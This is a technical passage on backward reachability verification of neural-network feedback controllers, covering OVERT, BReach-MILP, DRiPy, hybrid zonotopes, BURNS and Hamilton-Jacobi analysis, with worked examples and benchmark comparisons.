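The methods in the last two sections assume a linear plant, but few machines are linear. The torque that gravity exerts on a pendulum depends on the sine of its angle, and a car's sideways velocity is its speed times the sine of its heading.

One extra term makes the running example nonlinear:

x⁺ = 1.5x + 0.1x² + u, with u = −max(0, x).

The new term pushes the vehicle to the right, and the push grows with the vehicle's distance from zero. The obstacle [−1, 1], the operating region [−8, 8] and the control limits [−8, 0] stay the same. Solving two quadratic equations gives the exact one-step backprojection set, [−0.699, 1.531].

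An LP cannot describe this plant, because the points that satisfy an LP's constraints always form a convex set, and the state-control pairs that take the vehicle to the obstacle do not. From x = 0, the control u = −1 takes the vehicle to −1, the edge of the obstacle. From x = 4, u = −8 takes it to −0.4, inside the obstacle. If the set were convex, the midpoint of these two pairs, x = 2 with u = −4.5, would also take the vehicle to the obstacle, but it takes it to −1.1, which is outside.

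A general nonlinear solver would accept the constraint unchanged, but it can stop at a local optimum. If it returned 1.2 as the right end of the backprojection set, the set would omit the dangerous states between 1.2 and 1.531, and the safety proof would be wrong.

### Bounding the dynamics with OVERT

*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) handles nonlinear plants in forward analysis, and backward methods now reuse its algorithm. The algorithm encloses the plant between piecewise-linear bounds, which a MILP can represent. The enclosure contains every transition of the real plant, so a safety proof for the enclosure also holds for the plant. Fitting a ReLU network to the plant, as Vincent and Schwager did for the pendulum, also gives piecewise-linear dynamics, but a proof then covers only the fitted model.

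OVERT first splits the plant's formula into small steps. For f = sin(x² + y − log z), it introduces the variables

v₁ = x², v₂ = log z, v₃ = v₁ + y − v₂, f = sin v₃.

The equation for v₃ is linear, so it stays exact. Each of the others contains a function of one variable, which is much easier to bound than a function of three variables. Products have two inputs, so OVERT shifts and rescales both factors until they are positive and then uses x × y = exp(log x + log y).

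The next step is to bound each one-variable function. The pendulum model of Sidrane and colleagues needs bounds on the sine. Between 0 and π/2 the sine curve bends downward, so its chords lie below it and its tangents lie above it. OVERT chooses the points that minimise the area between the bound and the curve. For a lower bound made of two chords, the best point for them to meet is x = 0.881, where the curve's slope equals 2/π, the slope of the line between the two ends. The upper bound uses the tangents at the two ends, y = x and y = 1, which cross at x = 1.

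| x | Lower bound | sin x | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.881 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.811 | 0.841 | 1 |
| π/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For negative angles the curve bends upward, so the chords give the upper bound and the tangents give the lower bound. OVERT finds the points with a numerical solver, but an inaccurate point only loosens the bound, because every chord lies on the correct side of the curve. In the pendulum example OVERT also moves both bounds outward by 0.01, so that rounding errors cannot make them cross the curve.

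Using more chords and tangents tightens the bounds but adds integer variables to the MILP, because each kink between two pieces is a maximum or a minimum, like the kink in a ReLU.

### From OVERT to BReach-MILP

Rober and colleagues built BReach-MILP for nonlinear plants. It follows the stages of BReach-LP but solves MILPs instead of LPs.

The algorithm starts by running OVERT over the whole operating region. In the running example only x² needs bounds. Suppose OVERT uses five points of the curve, joining neighbouring points with chords for the upper bound and drawing a tangent at each point for the lower bound. Its area rule then spaces the points evenly, at −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. (These figures ignore the small outward margin.)

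The algorithm next solves two MILPs for each state variable, leaving out the network, to find a box containing the backreachable set. The box is [−0.909, 4.609], while the true backreachable set is [−0.699, 4.593].

BReach-MILP then runs OVERT again over this smaller box. The five points are now about 1.4 apart instead of 4, and the largest gap between the curve and either bound falls from 4 to about 0.5.

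The network comes in at this stage. For a neuron with input y between l and r, where l < 0 < r, and output z = max(0, y), the MILP contains a variable b that must equal 0 or 1 and the constraints

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ y − l(1 − b), z ≤ rb.

If b = 0, the last constraint forces z to zero, and y cannot be positive. If b = 1, the third constraint forces z to equal y, and y cannot be negative. Together the two cases reproduce the ReLU exactly. This is called a big-M encoding, after the constants l and r, which must be large enough in magnitude not to exclude any input that can occur. In the running example, l = −0.909 and r = 4.609.

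If b could take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints would describe the triangle that the LP methods use. MILP solvers usually start with this looser problem, then fix b to 0 or 1 where needed. A smaller box tightens the bounds on the plant and also speeds up the search, because it shrinks the triangles and leaves fewer neurons that can switch.

Solving two more MILPs for each state variable gives the box around the backprojection set. In the running example, this box is [−0.716, 1.543], about 1% longer than the true set. If the algorithm had kept the first OVERT bounds, the box would have been [−0.909, 2], which is 30% longer than the true set.

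The remaining error comes from the bounds on the plant and from the box, since the network's encoding is exact. Giving OVERT a stricter tolerance reduces the error from the bounds but adds integer variables. The error from the box depends on the shape of the true set. In the earlier example with a diagonal strip inside a square, even an exact encoding would return the whole square. The running example has only one state variable, so its 1% excess comes entirely from the bounds on x².

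### Several steps at once

BReach-MILP as described is a concrete method, so its box errors accumulate from step to step. A fully symbolic version would soon become too large, because a controller with 30 neurons can need 90 integer variables for three steps, not counting those for the plant.

Sidrane and colleagues therefore use a hybrid-symbolic method in their forward analysis, and Rober and colleagues adapted it to run backward. The algorithm computes concrete boxes for a few steps, solves one symbolic problem spanning those steps to get a tighter box, and then starts again from that box. The concrete boxes limit the domain over which the symbolic problem has to bound the plant and encode the network.

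Rober and colleagues tried this with a symbolic calculation after every third concrete step. The symbolic boxes were tighter than the concrete ones, but the bounds still loosened with each step back, partly because of the concrete steps and partly because the true sets became less and less rectangular.

### A fault that the backward sets exposed

The main test of BReach-MILP was a ground robot that moves in a plane:

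p_x⁺ = p_x + v cos θ, p_y⁺ = p_y + v sin θ.

The network takes the robot's position as input and outputs the speed v and the heading θ. It has three hidden layers of ten neurons, and Rober and colleagues trained it on about a million examples to steer the robot past a square obstacle at the origin. The robot starts to the left of the obstacle and may pass above or below it, a case where forward analysis with convex sets fails.

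BReach-MILP computed the backprojection sets for nine steps using only concrete boxes. None of the sets intersected the initial set, so a robot that starts there is safe for those nine steps.

With the nonlinear model, the sets unexpectedly moved further to the right at every step, away from the obstacle. They had stayed close to it with an earlier linear model of the robot, whose network outputs the two components of the velocity. Some states to the right of the obstacle therefore had to lead back into it, although the intended controller sends the robot away from it there. Rober and colleagues simulated the robot from states sampled in the first set and found that robots near the horizontal axis did turn left and drive into the obstacle.

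The cause was representing the heading as an angle between 0 and 2π, where both ends of the range point right. In the training examples, the heading is near 0 just above the axis and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so as the position crosses the axis, its output must pass through every heading in between, including π, which points left.

Whether this fault matters depends on where the robot starts. If the angles had run from −π to π, the jump would have been on the left side of the obstacle. According to Rober and colleagues, the backprojection sets would then have spread leftward into the initial set, and the system would have been unsafe. A yes-or-no safety answer for the original initial set would not have revealed this.

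### DRiPy and refinement without control limits

BReach-MILP derives its domain from the control limits, but a trained network often has no stated limits, so the user has to guess them. Limits that are too wide give a loose result, and limits that are too narrow may leave out dangerous states.

DRiPy (Domain Refinement with Polyhedral Enclosures), introduced by Akinwande and colleagues in the same 2026 paper as FABRIC, avoids the problem by taking the operating region as its first domain. In each pass, it bounds the plant and encodes the network over the current domain, then solves two MILPs per state variable to get a box that becomes the next domain. It stops when a pass shrinks the volume by less than about 1%, or after ten passes. DRIP refines its domain in a similar way for linear plants, using CROWN bounds.

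This works quickly in the running example. Using five points for the bounds on x² in every pass, as before, gives the following domains.

| Pass | Domain | Resulting set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−8, 8] | [−0.909, 2.000] |
| 2 | [−0.909, 2.000] | [−0.707, 1.540] |
| 3 | [−0.707, 1.540] | [−0.700, 1.531] |

The second pass does not use the control limits, but its set is slightly tighter than BReach-MILP's, and the third pass gives an almost exact set. Every pass represents the network exactly, so refinement cannot stall on the slope of a neuron's lower line, as it did with CROWN in the previous section. The bounds on the plant tighten automatically as the domain shrinks.

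DRiPy also replaces OVERT's description of the plant with a more compact one. For the car's forward movement, v cos θ, OVERT needs a chain of cosines, logarithms and an exponential, each with its own variables and bounds. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) instead places a grid of points over the values of θ and v and stores a lower and an upper bound on the function at each point. It divides the grid into triangles, and over each triangle the function lies between two planes, one through the three lower bounds and one through the three upper bounds.

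To build the enclosure, the algorithm bounds cos θ and v separately with OVERT's one-variable method, extends both bounds to the shared grid, and combines them point by point. For a sum, it adds the two lower values and the two upper values. For a difference, it gets the lower bound by subtracting the second function's upper value from the first's lower value, and the upper bound by subtracting the second's lower value from the first's upper value. This gives one geometric object for each of the plant's equations, but each additional variable in an equation multiplies the number of grid points.

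### DRiPy against HyBReach-MILP

Akinwande and colleagues compared DRiPy with the two-stage method of Rober and colleagues, which they call HyBReach-MILP. They used three benchmarks: TORA, a cart with four state variables; Unicycle, a simplified car with four; and Attitude, a rotating aircraft with six. Each benchmark had a small, a medium and a large controller, with 96 to 1,000 hidden neurons. All runs went five steps back and used symbolic constraints. The ranges below cover all three controller sizes.

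| System | Method | Time | Volume of computed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | HyBReach-MILP | 1.1–1.4 s | 0.139–0.144 |
| TORA | DRiPy, no refinement | 1.6–2.6 s | 0.157–0.167 |
| TORA | DRiPy, refined | 5.2–6.7 s | 0.041–0.042 |
| Unicycle | HyBReach-MILP | 4,740–5,501 s | 1,700–1,840 |
| Unicycle | DRiPy, no refinement | 55–101 s | 151 |
| Unicycle | DRiPy, refined | 125–1,898 s | 40–42 |
| Attitude | HyBReach-MILP | 1,872–2,257 s | 373,000 |
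| Attitude | DRiPy, no refinement | 78–146 s | 25,700 |
| Attitude | DRiPy, refined | 627–1,166 s | 125 |

With refinement, DRiPy's sets were about 3.5 times smaller than the baseline's on TORA, over 40 times smaller on Unicycle and over 2,900 times smaller on Attitude. DRiPy was also faster on the two harder systems, but took more than four times as long on TORA. Without refinement, its TORA sets were slightly larger than the baseline's, because OVERT's description of the plant is more precise when the solver can handle it.

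The large ratios partly reflect time limits. Each solver call could run for up to 15 minutes, and the HyBReach-MILP baseline often reached that limit. A solver that stops early still gives a valid bound, but it can be very loose, and the comparison uses these bounds. On Attitude, the baseline's box fills about 63% of the operating region. The baseline also had to use a coarser OVERT setting there because it timed out with the one DRiPy used.

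HyBReach-MILP was also at a disadvantage because the benchmarks do not specify control limits, so Akinwande and colleagues found limits with a parameter search. An engineer who knows a motor's true limits might get a smaller first domain and a better result. The comparison shows how the methods perform when the limits are not given, which is the case DRiPy was designed for.

The comparison includes no estimate of the true sets, so the volumes do not show how close DRiPy comes to them. On Attitude, the refined box has a volume of 125, while the unsafe set has a volume of about 0.0004. Some of that growth may be real, because five steps of the dynamics can spread a set out, and the rest is over-approximation.

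DRiPy's proof also depends on an operating region that contains every relevant state. In the benchmark description, the car's operating region limits its speed to between −1 and 1, but its initial speed is about 1.5. This is probably a misprint. If the region did stop at 1, it would exclude the starting states, and we could not use the computed sets to prove those states safe.

### Keeping a union of polytopes

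Zhang and colleagues used hybrid zonotopes to compute exact backward sets for linear plants, which avoids the box error. But hybrid zonotopes have only flat faces, so they cannot represent curved dynamics exactly. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) therefore encloses the plant's dynamics first and keeps everything else exact.

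One method builds a hybrid zonotope that contains every triple of a state, a control and the resulting next state, and a second that contains every pair of a state and the control the network chooses for it. It then requires the two sets to agree on the state and the control, and the next state to lie in the target. This gives the backward set in closed form, as it does for linear plants. If the network is a ReLU network, the only error in one step comes from overapproximating the plant's dynamics. The method also covers tanh and sigmoid controllers, but it has to enclose those activation functions too.

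Either OVERT or a special ordered set (SOS) approximation can enclose the plant. An SOS approximation joins points on the curve with straight segments, then thickens them everywhere by the largest error. OVERT's bounds usually fit better because they are tight near the points where they touch the curve and wider only between them. For one function with N points, both need N − 1 binary coefficients. OVERT also needs 4N − 4 continuous coefficients and 2N equations, while SOS needs 2N + 2 continuous coefficients and N + 4 equations.

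A plant with a single sine term would therefore add only four binary variables per step, while a network adds up to one per neuron. For small plants, the difficulty of the final MILP still depends mainly on the network.

Plants with more variables need a way to keep the enclosure's description small. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (Siefert, Bird and colleagues, 2023) splits the plant into functions of one or two variables, much as OVERT does, but keeps products as two-variable functions instead of rewriting them with logarithms. Its pendulum model has two state variables and one control, and needs only three nonlinear pieces: sin θ, cos θ, and the product of cos θ and the angular speed. The size of the description grows with the number of pieces, whereas a grid over all the variables would grow exponentially with the number of variables.

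Siefert and colleagues use this construction for forward analysis of systems with neural controllers, including a pendulum and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They combine the plant and the controller into one set of pairs, each containing a state and its successor, and find the next forward set by restricting the states to the current set. Restricting the successors to the target would instead give the backward set, which is essentially what Zhang, Zhang and Xu do. The same encoding of the plant and controller therefore works in both directions, provided its domain covers the states each direction needs.

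## What do over-approximations and under-approximations each prove?

Bounds on a network or a plant turn one next state into many. The real loop takes a state x to a single successor f(x), while the relaxed loop allows a whole set of successors, f̂(x), which always contains the real one. From some states, part of that set hits the target and part of it misses. An analyst who keeps such states gets an over-approximation of the backprojection set, and one who discards them gets an under-approximation:

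over-approximation = all x for which some y in f̂(x) lies in the target

under-approximation = all x for which every y in f̂(x) lies in the target

The true successor f(x) is one of the relaxed successors. If f(x) lies in the target, then some relaxed successor does, so the over-approximation contains every state of the true set. If every relaxed successor lies in the target, then f(x) does too, so the under-approximation contains only states of the true set. With a very loose relaxation, both sets are still correct but can be uninformative, because the over-approximation can fill the whole operating region and the under-approximation can be empty.

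### The running example from both sides

In the running example, relaxing the network over [−2/3, 6] happens to give an exact under-approximation, so we need a wider domain to see a difference. If the control limits were [−8, 2] instead of [−8, 0], the backreachable set would be [−2, 6]. Over this interval, the upper side of the triangle around the neuron is 0.75x + 1.5. The smallest relaxed next position is therefore 0.75x − 1.5. The largest is always the real next position, because the two lower sides of the triangle follow the ReLU exactly.

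| Position x | Relaxed next positions | Real next position | What the relaxation proves about [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.25 to −1.5 | −1.5 | the vehicle misses |
| 0 | −1.5 to 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 1 | −0.75 to 0.5 | 0.5 | the vehicle hits |
| 3 | 0.75 to 1.5 | 1.5 | nothing |
| 4 | 1.5 to 2 | 2 | the vehicle misses |

Some relaxed successor lies in the obstacle when x is between −2/3 and 10/3, and every relaxed successor does when x is between 2/3 and 2. The computed sets therefore enclose the true one from both sides:

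[2/3, 2] ⊂ [−2/3, 2] ⊂ [−2/3, 10/3]

The relaxation does not determine whether vehicles in two intervals hit the obstacle. The network drives every vehicle between −2/3 and 2/3 into the obstacle and every vehicle between 2 and 10/3 past it.

### Which set proves which claim

| Claim about the starting states | Set to compute | Test |
|---|---|---|
| All of them avoid the obstacle | over-approximation for the obstacle | no start lies inside any of the sets |
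| At least one hits the obstacle | under-approximation for the obstacle | some start lies inside one of the sets |
| All of them reach the goal | under-approximation for the goal | every start lies inside |
| At least one misses the goal | over-approximation for the goal | some start lies outside all of the sets |

A failed test neither proves nor disproves its claim. For instance, the system may still be safe from a start inside the over-approximation for the obstacle, as in the example of the vehicle at x = 3.

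Swapping the two kinds of set gives false proofs. If the vehicles start in [−0.5, 0.5], none of them lies in the under-approximation [2/3, 2], but the network drives them all into the obstacle. If [−1, 1] is instead a charging station that the vehicles should reach, the starting positions in [2.5, 3] all lie in the over-approximation, but the network takes vehicles from there to positions between 1.25 and 1.5, outside the station.

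Simulating a single crash also proves that a system is unsafe, and it usually takes far less computing than an under-approximation. For an obstacle, the under-approximation is worth computing when the analyst wants a whole region of starting states that lead to a crash, for example to forbid them in operation. Simulating one trajectory is not enough for a goal, because the analyst must show that every starting state reaches it.

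### When the next state is uncertain

A disturbance also gives each state several successors, but all of them can actually occur. With a gust of wind w between −0.1 and 0.1, the running example becomes x⁺ = 1.5x + u + w. The may-set contains the states from which some disturbance leads into the target, and the must-set contains those from which every disturbance does. If the target is the obstacle [−1, 1], the may-set is about [−0.73, 2.2] and the must-set is [−0.6, 1.8]. Without wind, both sets are [−2/3, 2]. Whether a vehicle at 1.9 crashes depends on the wind, so a tighter relaxation cannot determine it in advance.

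Proving that a system avoids an obstacle requires an over-approximation of the may-set, because one disturbance is enough to cause a crash, while proving that it reaches a goal requires an under-approximation of the must-set. Akinwande and colleagues call these the outer set and the inner set. The inner set lies inside the must-set, which lies inside the may-set, which lies inside the outer set. For an obstacle, an under-approximation of the may-set can also refute a safety claim, because every state in it crashes under at least one disturbance.

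These sets are easy to confuse. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a short forerunner of the FABRIC paper, uses the "every successor" condition to define the earlier states for both goals and obstacles. That definition is wrong for obstacles. A vehicle at x = 2 lies outside the must-set [−0.6, 1.8], but a gust of −0.1 puts it at 0.9, inside the obstacle. The paper's optimisation problem lets the solver choose the disturbance, so it bounds the may-set, which is the right one for an obstacle. The FABRIC paper defines the two sets separately, but its benchmarks barely test the difference, since the car's only disturbance is a term of at most 0.0001 in its speed equation and the aircraft has none.

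### A formula for linear plants

For a linear plant and a box-shaped target, Everett and colleagues derived a formula for the under-approximation. Like BReach-LP, their algorithm starts from CROWN's bounds over a box around the backreachable set. It combines the plant with those bounds to get a lowest and a highest possible next value for each state variable, both linear in x. The sign of each entry of the matrix B determines whether the upper or the lower bound on a control gives the highest value. The formula requires the lowest next value to be at least the target's lower edge and the highest to be at most its upper edge.

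In the running example, these conditions are 0.75x − 1.5 ≥ −1 and 0.5x ≤ 1, which give [2/3, 2] directly.

A formula is enough for the under-approximation because its condition, that every relaxed successor lies in the target box, can be checked one variable at a time. It holds exactly when the smallest and largest values of each variable lie within the box. The over-approximation keeps a state if some relaxed successor lies in the target, which requires considering the variables together. One control might bring a drone's position into the target and another its speed, while no single control does both. Separate checks would keep that state needlessly, so the LP methods treat the control as an unknown shared by all the variables.

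The formula returns an empty set when the target is narrower than the error in the bounds. If the target were only [−0.1, 0.1], the set would be empty, although the network does take vehicles from [−1/15, 1/5] into the target. Everett and colleagues therefore split the backreachable box into equal cells, though they warn that a cell can still give an empty set. Splitting [−2, 6] in half at 2 extends the under-approximation of the original obstacle from [2/3, 2] to [0, 2], and splitting at 0 would make it exact.

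Errors also accumulate over several steps, but they shrink the set instead of enlarging it. With [2/3, 2] as the next target and the same control limits, the formula gives [2.35, 4] for the second step, while the true set is [−4/9, 4]. The computed set covered half of the true set after one step and covers 37% after two. With several state variables, more of the set is lost because the formula needs a box as its target, but each step produces a polytope or a union of polytopes, so the analyst has to fit a box inside it. A box drawn around it would contain states that miss the target, which would invalidate the proof.

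The same test works on a network without a plant. PREMAP (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025), the method that covered part of a parking area with polytopes, approximates the set of inputs for which a network's output meets given linear conditions. For a condition of the form "output at least c", the inputs where a linear lower bound on the output is at least c form an under-approximation, because the real output is at least c there too. The inputs where a linear upper bound is at least c form an over-approximation. Splitting the input region tightens both.

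### BURNS and the nearest counterexample

*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026; preprint 2024) adapts an idea from research on image classifiers to nonlinear plants. A robustness checker takes an image labeled "cat" and looks for the smallest change that gives it another label. Every image closer than that must still be labeled "cat", so the checker has found a ball inside the set of images labeled "cat".

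Their algorithm replaces the label with the goal and the classifier with several steps of the closed loop:

1. Draw random states from the operating region and simulate them until one reaches the goal after t steps. This state becomes the centre of a ball.
2. Find the state nearest to the centre that fails to reach the interior of the goal after t steps, by solving a MILP that contains the plant and the network at every step.
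3. Keep the ball whose radius is the distance to that state. Every state strictly inside it reaches the goal.
4. Repeat from other centres and take the union of the balls.

In the running example with goal [−1, 1], the ball centred at 1 is [0, 2], because the nearest state that fails to reach the goal's interior is 2, which lands on the goal's edge. The ball centred at 0 extends to −2/3 on the left, so it is [−2/3, 2/3]. The union of the two balls, [−2/3, 2], is the exact set.

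With a nonlinear plant, the MILP contains OVERT's bounds instead of the plant itself. The under-approximation remains valid even though these bounds over-approximate the dynamics, because the looser dynamics allow additional counterexamples, which can only bring the nearest one closer and shrink the ball. For instance, relaxing the network as in the table above would move the counterexample nearest the centre 1 from 2 to 2/3 and shrink the ball to [2/3, 4/3]. If the solver runs out of time, the radius must be the distance below which it has ruled out counterexamples, because a closer one than the best found so far may still exist.

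Sidrane and Tumova prove a goal-reaching claim by showing that the starting set lies inside the union of the sets for all the steps, so different vehicles may arrive at different times. The backward condition of Akinwande and colleagues is stricter because it requires one time step whose set contains all the starts. In the running example, the starting set [−0.6, 3] lies inside the union of the exact sets [−2/3, 2] and [−4/9, 4] but inside neither alone. Checking that a polytope lies inside a union is harder than checking that it lies inside a single set, and the preprint includes a method for it.

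The method solves one MILP per ball at each step, and the MILP at step t is about t times as large as a one-step problem. It also depends on randomly sampled states landing in the backward set, which becomes unlikely when the state has many dimensions.

### Proposing a box and checking it forward

Akinwande and colleagues separate proposing a candidate set from verifying it. A box is contained in the backprojection set if its forward image lies inside the target, which is guaranteed when an over-approximation of that image lies inside the target. A forward over-approximation can therefore certify a backward under-approximation. The over-approximation only has to cover one or a few steps, and the candidate box can come from any source, including random samples.

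The search starts from the box that encloses the may-set, so it doesn't need to cover the rest of the operating region. Three methods generate candidates inside the box.

**SHARP** shrinks the enclosing box towards its centre, by a separate factor for each variable, and looks for the largest version that passes the forward check. In the running example, the enclosing box [−2/3, 10/3] has its centre at 4/3. The right end must move down to 2, which moves the left end up to 2/3, so SHARP returns [2/3, 2] and misses half of the true set. It also runs a forward check for every size it tries.

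**CRISP** samples the enclosing box densely and marks each sample as positive if the loop takes it into the target. It then finds the largest box inside the convex hull of the positive samples, the smallest convex shape around them. This box can be off-centre, so in the running example it covers nearly all of [−2/3, 2]. The method fails if the true set has a hole or several pieces. For the doubled controller, whose earlier states form two pieces, [−2/3, −1/3] and [1, 2], the box also covers the gap, so the forward check rejects it.

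**CLEAN** finds the largest box that contains no negative sample, which can isolate the piece [1, 2]. To exclude a negative sample, the box must end before it in at least one state variable, and binary variables encode the choice of which one. The problem is therefore a MILP that grows with the number of samples and state variables.

When CRISP or CLEAN rejects a candidate, it draws the next round of samples from that candidate. After ten failures, the algorithm returns the empty set. To handle several steps, each accepted box can serve as the next target, or the forward check can cover all the steps in a single problem.

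### How the methods compare

Akinwande and colleagues tested these methods and BURNS five steps back from the goal on TORA, Unicycle and Attitude, the three benchmarks they had used for DRiPy. Each cell below gives the set's volume, then the time, as ranges over the three controller sizes.

| Method | TORA (4 variables) | Unicycle (4 variables) | Attitude (6 variables) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BURNS | 0.00047–0.00064, 33–66 s | none, 606–1,524 s | none |
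| SHARP | 0.000019–0.000077, 7–11 s | 0.0059, 126–219 s | 0.00013, about 5 h |
| CRISP | 0.00038, 9–14 s | 0.0086–0.034, 117–191 s | 0.00067–0.00069, about 1.5 h |
| CLEAN | 0.0000024, 7–10 s | 0.015–0.017, 36–73 s | 0.00041–0.00045, about 4 h |

BURNS found the largest sets on TORA, between 1.2 and 1.7 times the size of CRISP's, but took about four times as long. On the other two benchmarks, BURNS found no set with any volume, while the three new methods found one in every case. CRISP was the best of the three overall, and CLEAN beat it only on Unicycle with the largest controller.

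The BURNS result is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Akinwande and colleagues wrote their own implementation from the description in the preprint, so they tested neither the original code nor the 2026 conference version. On Attitude, they also had to give BURNS the same coarser bounds on the plant as HyBReach-MILP. On Unicycle, the likely cause of the result is the 600-second limit on each solver call, because a solver that stops before it has ruled out counterexamples at any distance leaves a ball of radius zero.

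On Attitude, BURNS had trouble finding centres. The operating region there is about 590,000 times as large as the goal, and the implementation ran out of memory beyond 50 million samples. If the true backward set were only as large as CRISP's box, 50 million samples would have about a 6% chance of hitting it at least once. Sampling inside the enclosing box, as CRISP and CLEAN do, avoids most of the wasted samples, and the BURNS method would also allow this.

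Akinwande and colleagues call their sets certified and those from BURNS uncertified, although Sidrane and Tumova prove that the balls BURNS computes are valid. The difference is that the new methods run a separate forward check on each finished set. This check can expose an error in the code that produced the set, which matters when an algorithm is reimplemented.

All the certified sets are small compared with the goals. The goal for Attitude is a box of side 1, and CRISP's set has less than a thousandth of its volume, though a six-dimensional cube of that volume would still be about 0.3 wide in each variable. The experiment did not estimate the true sets, so it is unknown how much of them the methods miss. Computing five steps took five hours, which makes longer horizons difficult, but an analyst can cover the remaining steps by forward analysis, using the inner set as the goal.

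### Training a controller to follow the sets

Under-approximations can also guide the design of a controller. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) start with a planned path that leads a vehicle around obstacles to a target, then work backward along it, computing a zonotope around each point. From every state in one zonotope, some admissible control takes the vehicle into the next under every disturbance. It is enough that such a control exists, because the designer is still free to choose the control at this stage.

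A network then learns to choose the control input. For each time step, Xu and colleagues draw 100 states from the zonotope, 60 of them near its edge, where steering back to the path is hardest. They train the network on 70 of these states and use the other 30 to decide when to stop training. The training penalises the distance between the next state and the centre of the next zonotope, and adds a penalty if the state falls outside a slightly shrunken copy of that zonotope, which leaves room for the disturbance.

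The zonotopes prove that a suitable control exists, but not that the trained network picks it. Xu and colleagues state that their network has no formal guarantee, and they argue that reachability tools cannot handle the many time steps of a tracking task. A proof might not require analyzing all the steps together, since it would be enough to show for each step that the network's control takes every state in one zonotope into the next. A tool would still have to handle the network's multiplications and tanh functions as well as its ReLUs.

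They used a statistical test instead. On a simulated car with a position and a heading, they ran 1,000 random trials for each of three planned paths, and every trial avoided the obstacles and reached the target. If one more trial is drawn from the same distribution, each of the 1,001 trials is equally likely to be the worst, so the new one has at most a 1 in 1,001 chance of being worse than all the others, which gives their 99.9% confidence. This figure applies to the distribution of starts and disturbances in the simulation, and it allows for rare failures that a proof would rule out.

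For one path, the starting zonotope was also enlarged by 10%, 20% and 30%, and all 1,000 trials at each size succeeded. The network evidently succeeded from some starting states that the under-approximation had left out.

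## How does Hamilton-Jacobi analysis find the unsafe states?

The methods described so far advance in time steps and store each set as boxes, polytopes or balls. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis works in continuous time and stores the set as a function of the state. The function's sign shows whether a state is dangerous. The set can therefore have any shape, and the plant can be nonlinear. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, trace the approach to the theory of differential games, in which two players with opposite aims influence the same system.

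In continuous time, the plant gives the rate at which the state changes, ẋ = f(x, u, d), where d is a disturbance such as wind. Each step of the running example added 0.5x + u to the position, so its continuous version is

ẋ = 0.5x + u, with u = −max(0, x).

A vehicle on the left still drifts away from the obstacle [−1, 1], and one on the right still moves towards it. A vehicle that starts at a positive x is at xe^(−s/2) after s seconds. The numbers differ a little from the stepwise version's.

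### Turning a set into a function

The analyst first chooses a function l(x) that is zero or negative exactly on the unsafe set. The usual choice is the signed distance to the edge of the set, which for the obstacle is l(x) = |x| − 1.

Time runs from a negative value t up to 0, so the horizon is |t| seconds long. The value function V(x, t) is the smallest value of l along the trajectory from x, when the control maximizes this smallest value and the disturbance minimizes it. With these inputs, the system stays outside the unsafe set for the whole horizon if V is positive, and enters it at some point if V is zero or negative.

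In the running example the network fixes the control and there is no wind, so we can write V down directly. For positive x the closest approach comes at the end of the horizon, and for negative x it comes at the start:

V(x, t) = xe^(t/2) − 1 for x ≥ 0, and V(x, t) = −x − 1 for x < 0.

With a horizon of two seconds, the vehicle starting at x = 5 gets to x = 1.84, and V is its remaining distance to the obstacle's edge, 0.84. With a horizon of four seconds, V is −0.32, so the vehicle crashes.

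For most systems no such formula exists, and the analyst has to solve an equation for V:

min(∂V/∂t + H, l − V) = 0, with V(x, 0) = l(x),

where H, the Hamiltonian, is

H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

H is the rate at which V changes because the state moves, under the best control and the worst disturbance. At every state and time, neither of the two terms in the equation is negative and at least one is zero.

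The first term is zero where the closest approach is still ahead. V then stays constant along the path, because moving forward in time does not change how close the vehicle will eventually get. In the example, this holds for positive x, where ∂V/∂t = 0.5xe^(t/2) and H = −0.5xe^(t/2). The second term is zero where the closest approach is happening now, so V equals l. In the example, this holds for negative x. The condition V(x, 0) = l(x) holds because, over a horizon of zero length, the system is only ever in its starting state.

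V can have kinks, as it does here at x = 0, where its slope has no single value. V then solves the equation in a generalised sense and is called the viscosity solution.

### Why safety needs a tube

The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, from which the system enters the unsafe set at some time within the horizon. Solving for V to the left and right of zero gives the tube [−1, e^(|t|/2)], or [−1, 2.72] for a two-second horizon. The set of states from which the vehicle is inside the obstacle exactly at the end of the two seconds is smaller, [−0.37, 2.72]. It omits vehicles that drift out of the obstacle, as the later sets Pₜ did.

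In the stepwise version we dealt with this by checking every Pₜ, but that is not enough with a free control. The control that avoids the obstacle at one second may differ from the one that avoids it at two seconds, so a state can lie outside the sets for both times even though no single control avoids the obstacle throughout. This is why, in Mitchell's 2006 comparison, only the tube always gave the right answer when the input is chosen to keep the system safe.

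Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that the states with V ≤ 0 are the tube. If the game were scored only at the final time, the control could escape by driving through the unsafe set and out the other side. They therefore gave the disturbance an extra input that can slow or freeze the system, so a path that enters the unsafe set can be held there until the end. This input multiplies the velocity, and hence H, by a number between 0 and 1. The worst choice is 1 when H is negative and 0 when H is positive, which turns the equation into ∂V/∂t + min(0, H) = 0. In the running example, both forms of the equation give the same V.

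Two decades later, *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) showed that the theorem also requires the velocities available to the disturbance to form a convex set. In the paper's counterexample, a point moves forward at constant speed past a single-point obstacle. The disturbance must push sideways at full strength, either left or right, at every moment. By switching direction fast enough, it can bring the moving point arbitrarily close to the obstacle, so V = 0. But its first push moves the point slightly to one side, and the control can then push the same way and prevent the disturbance from ever undoing that shift, so the system is safe even though V = 0.

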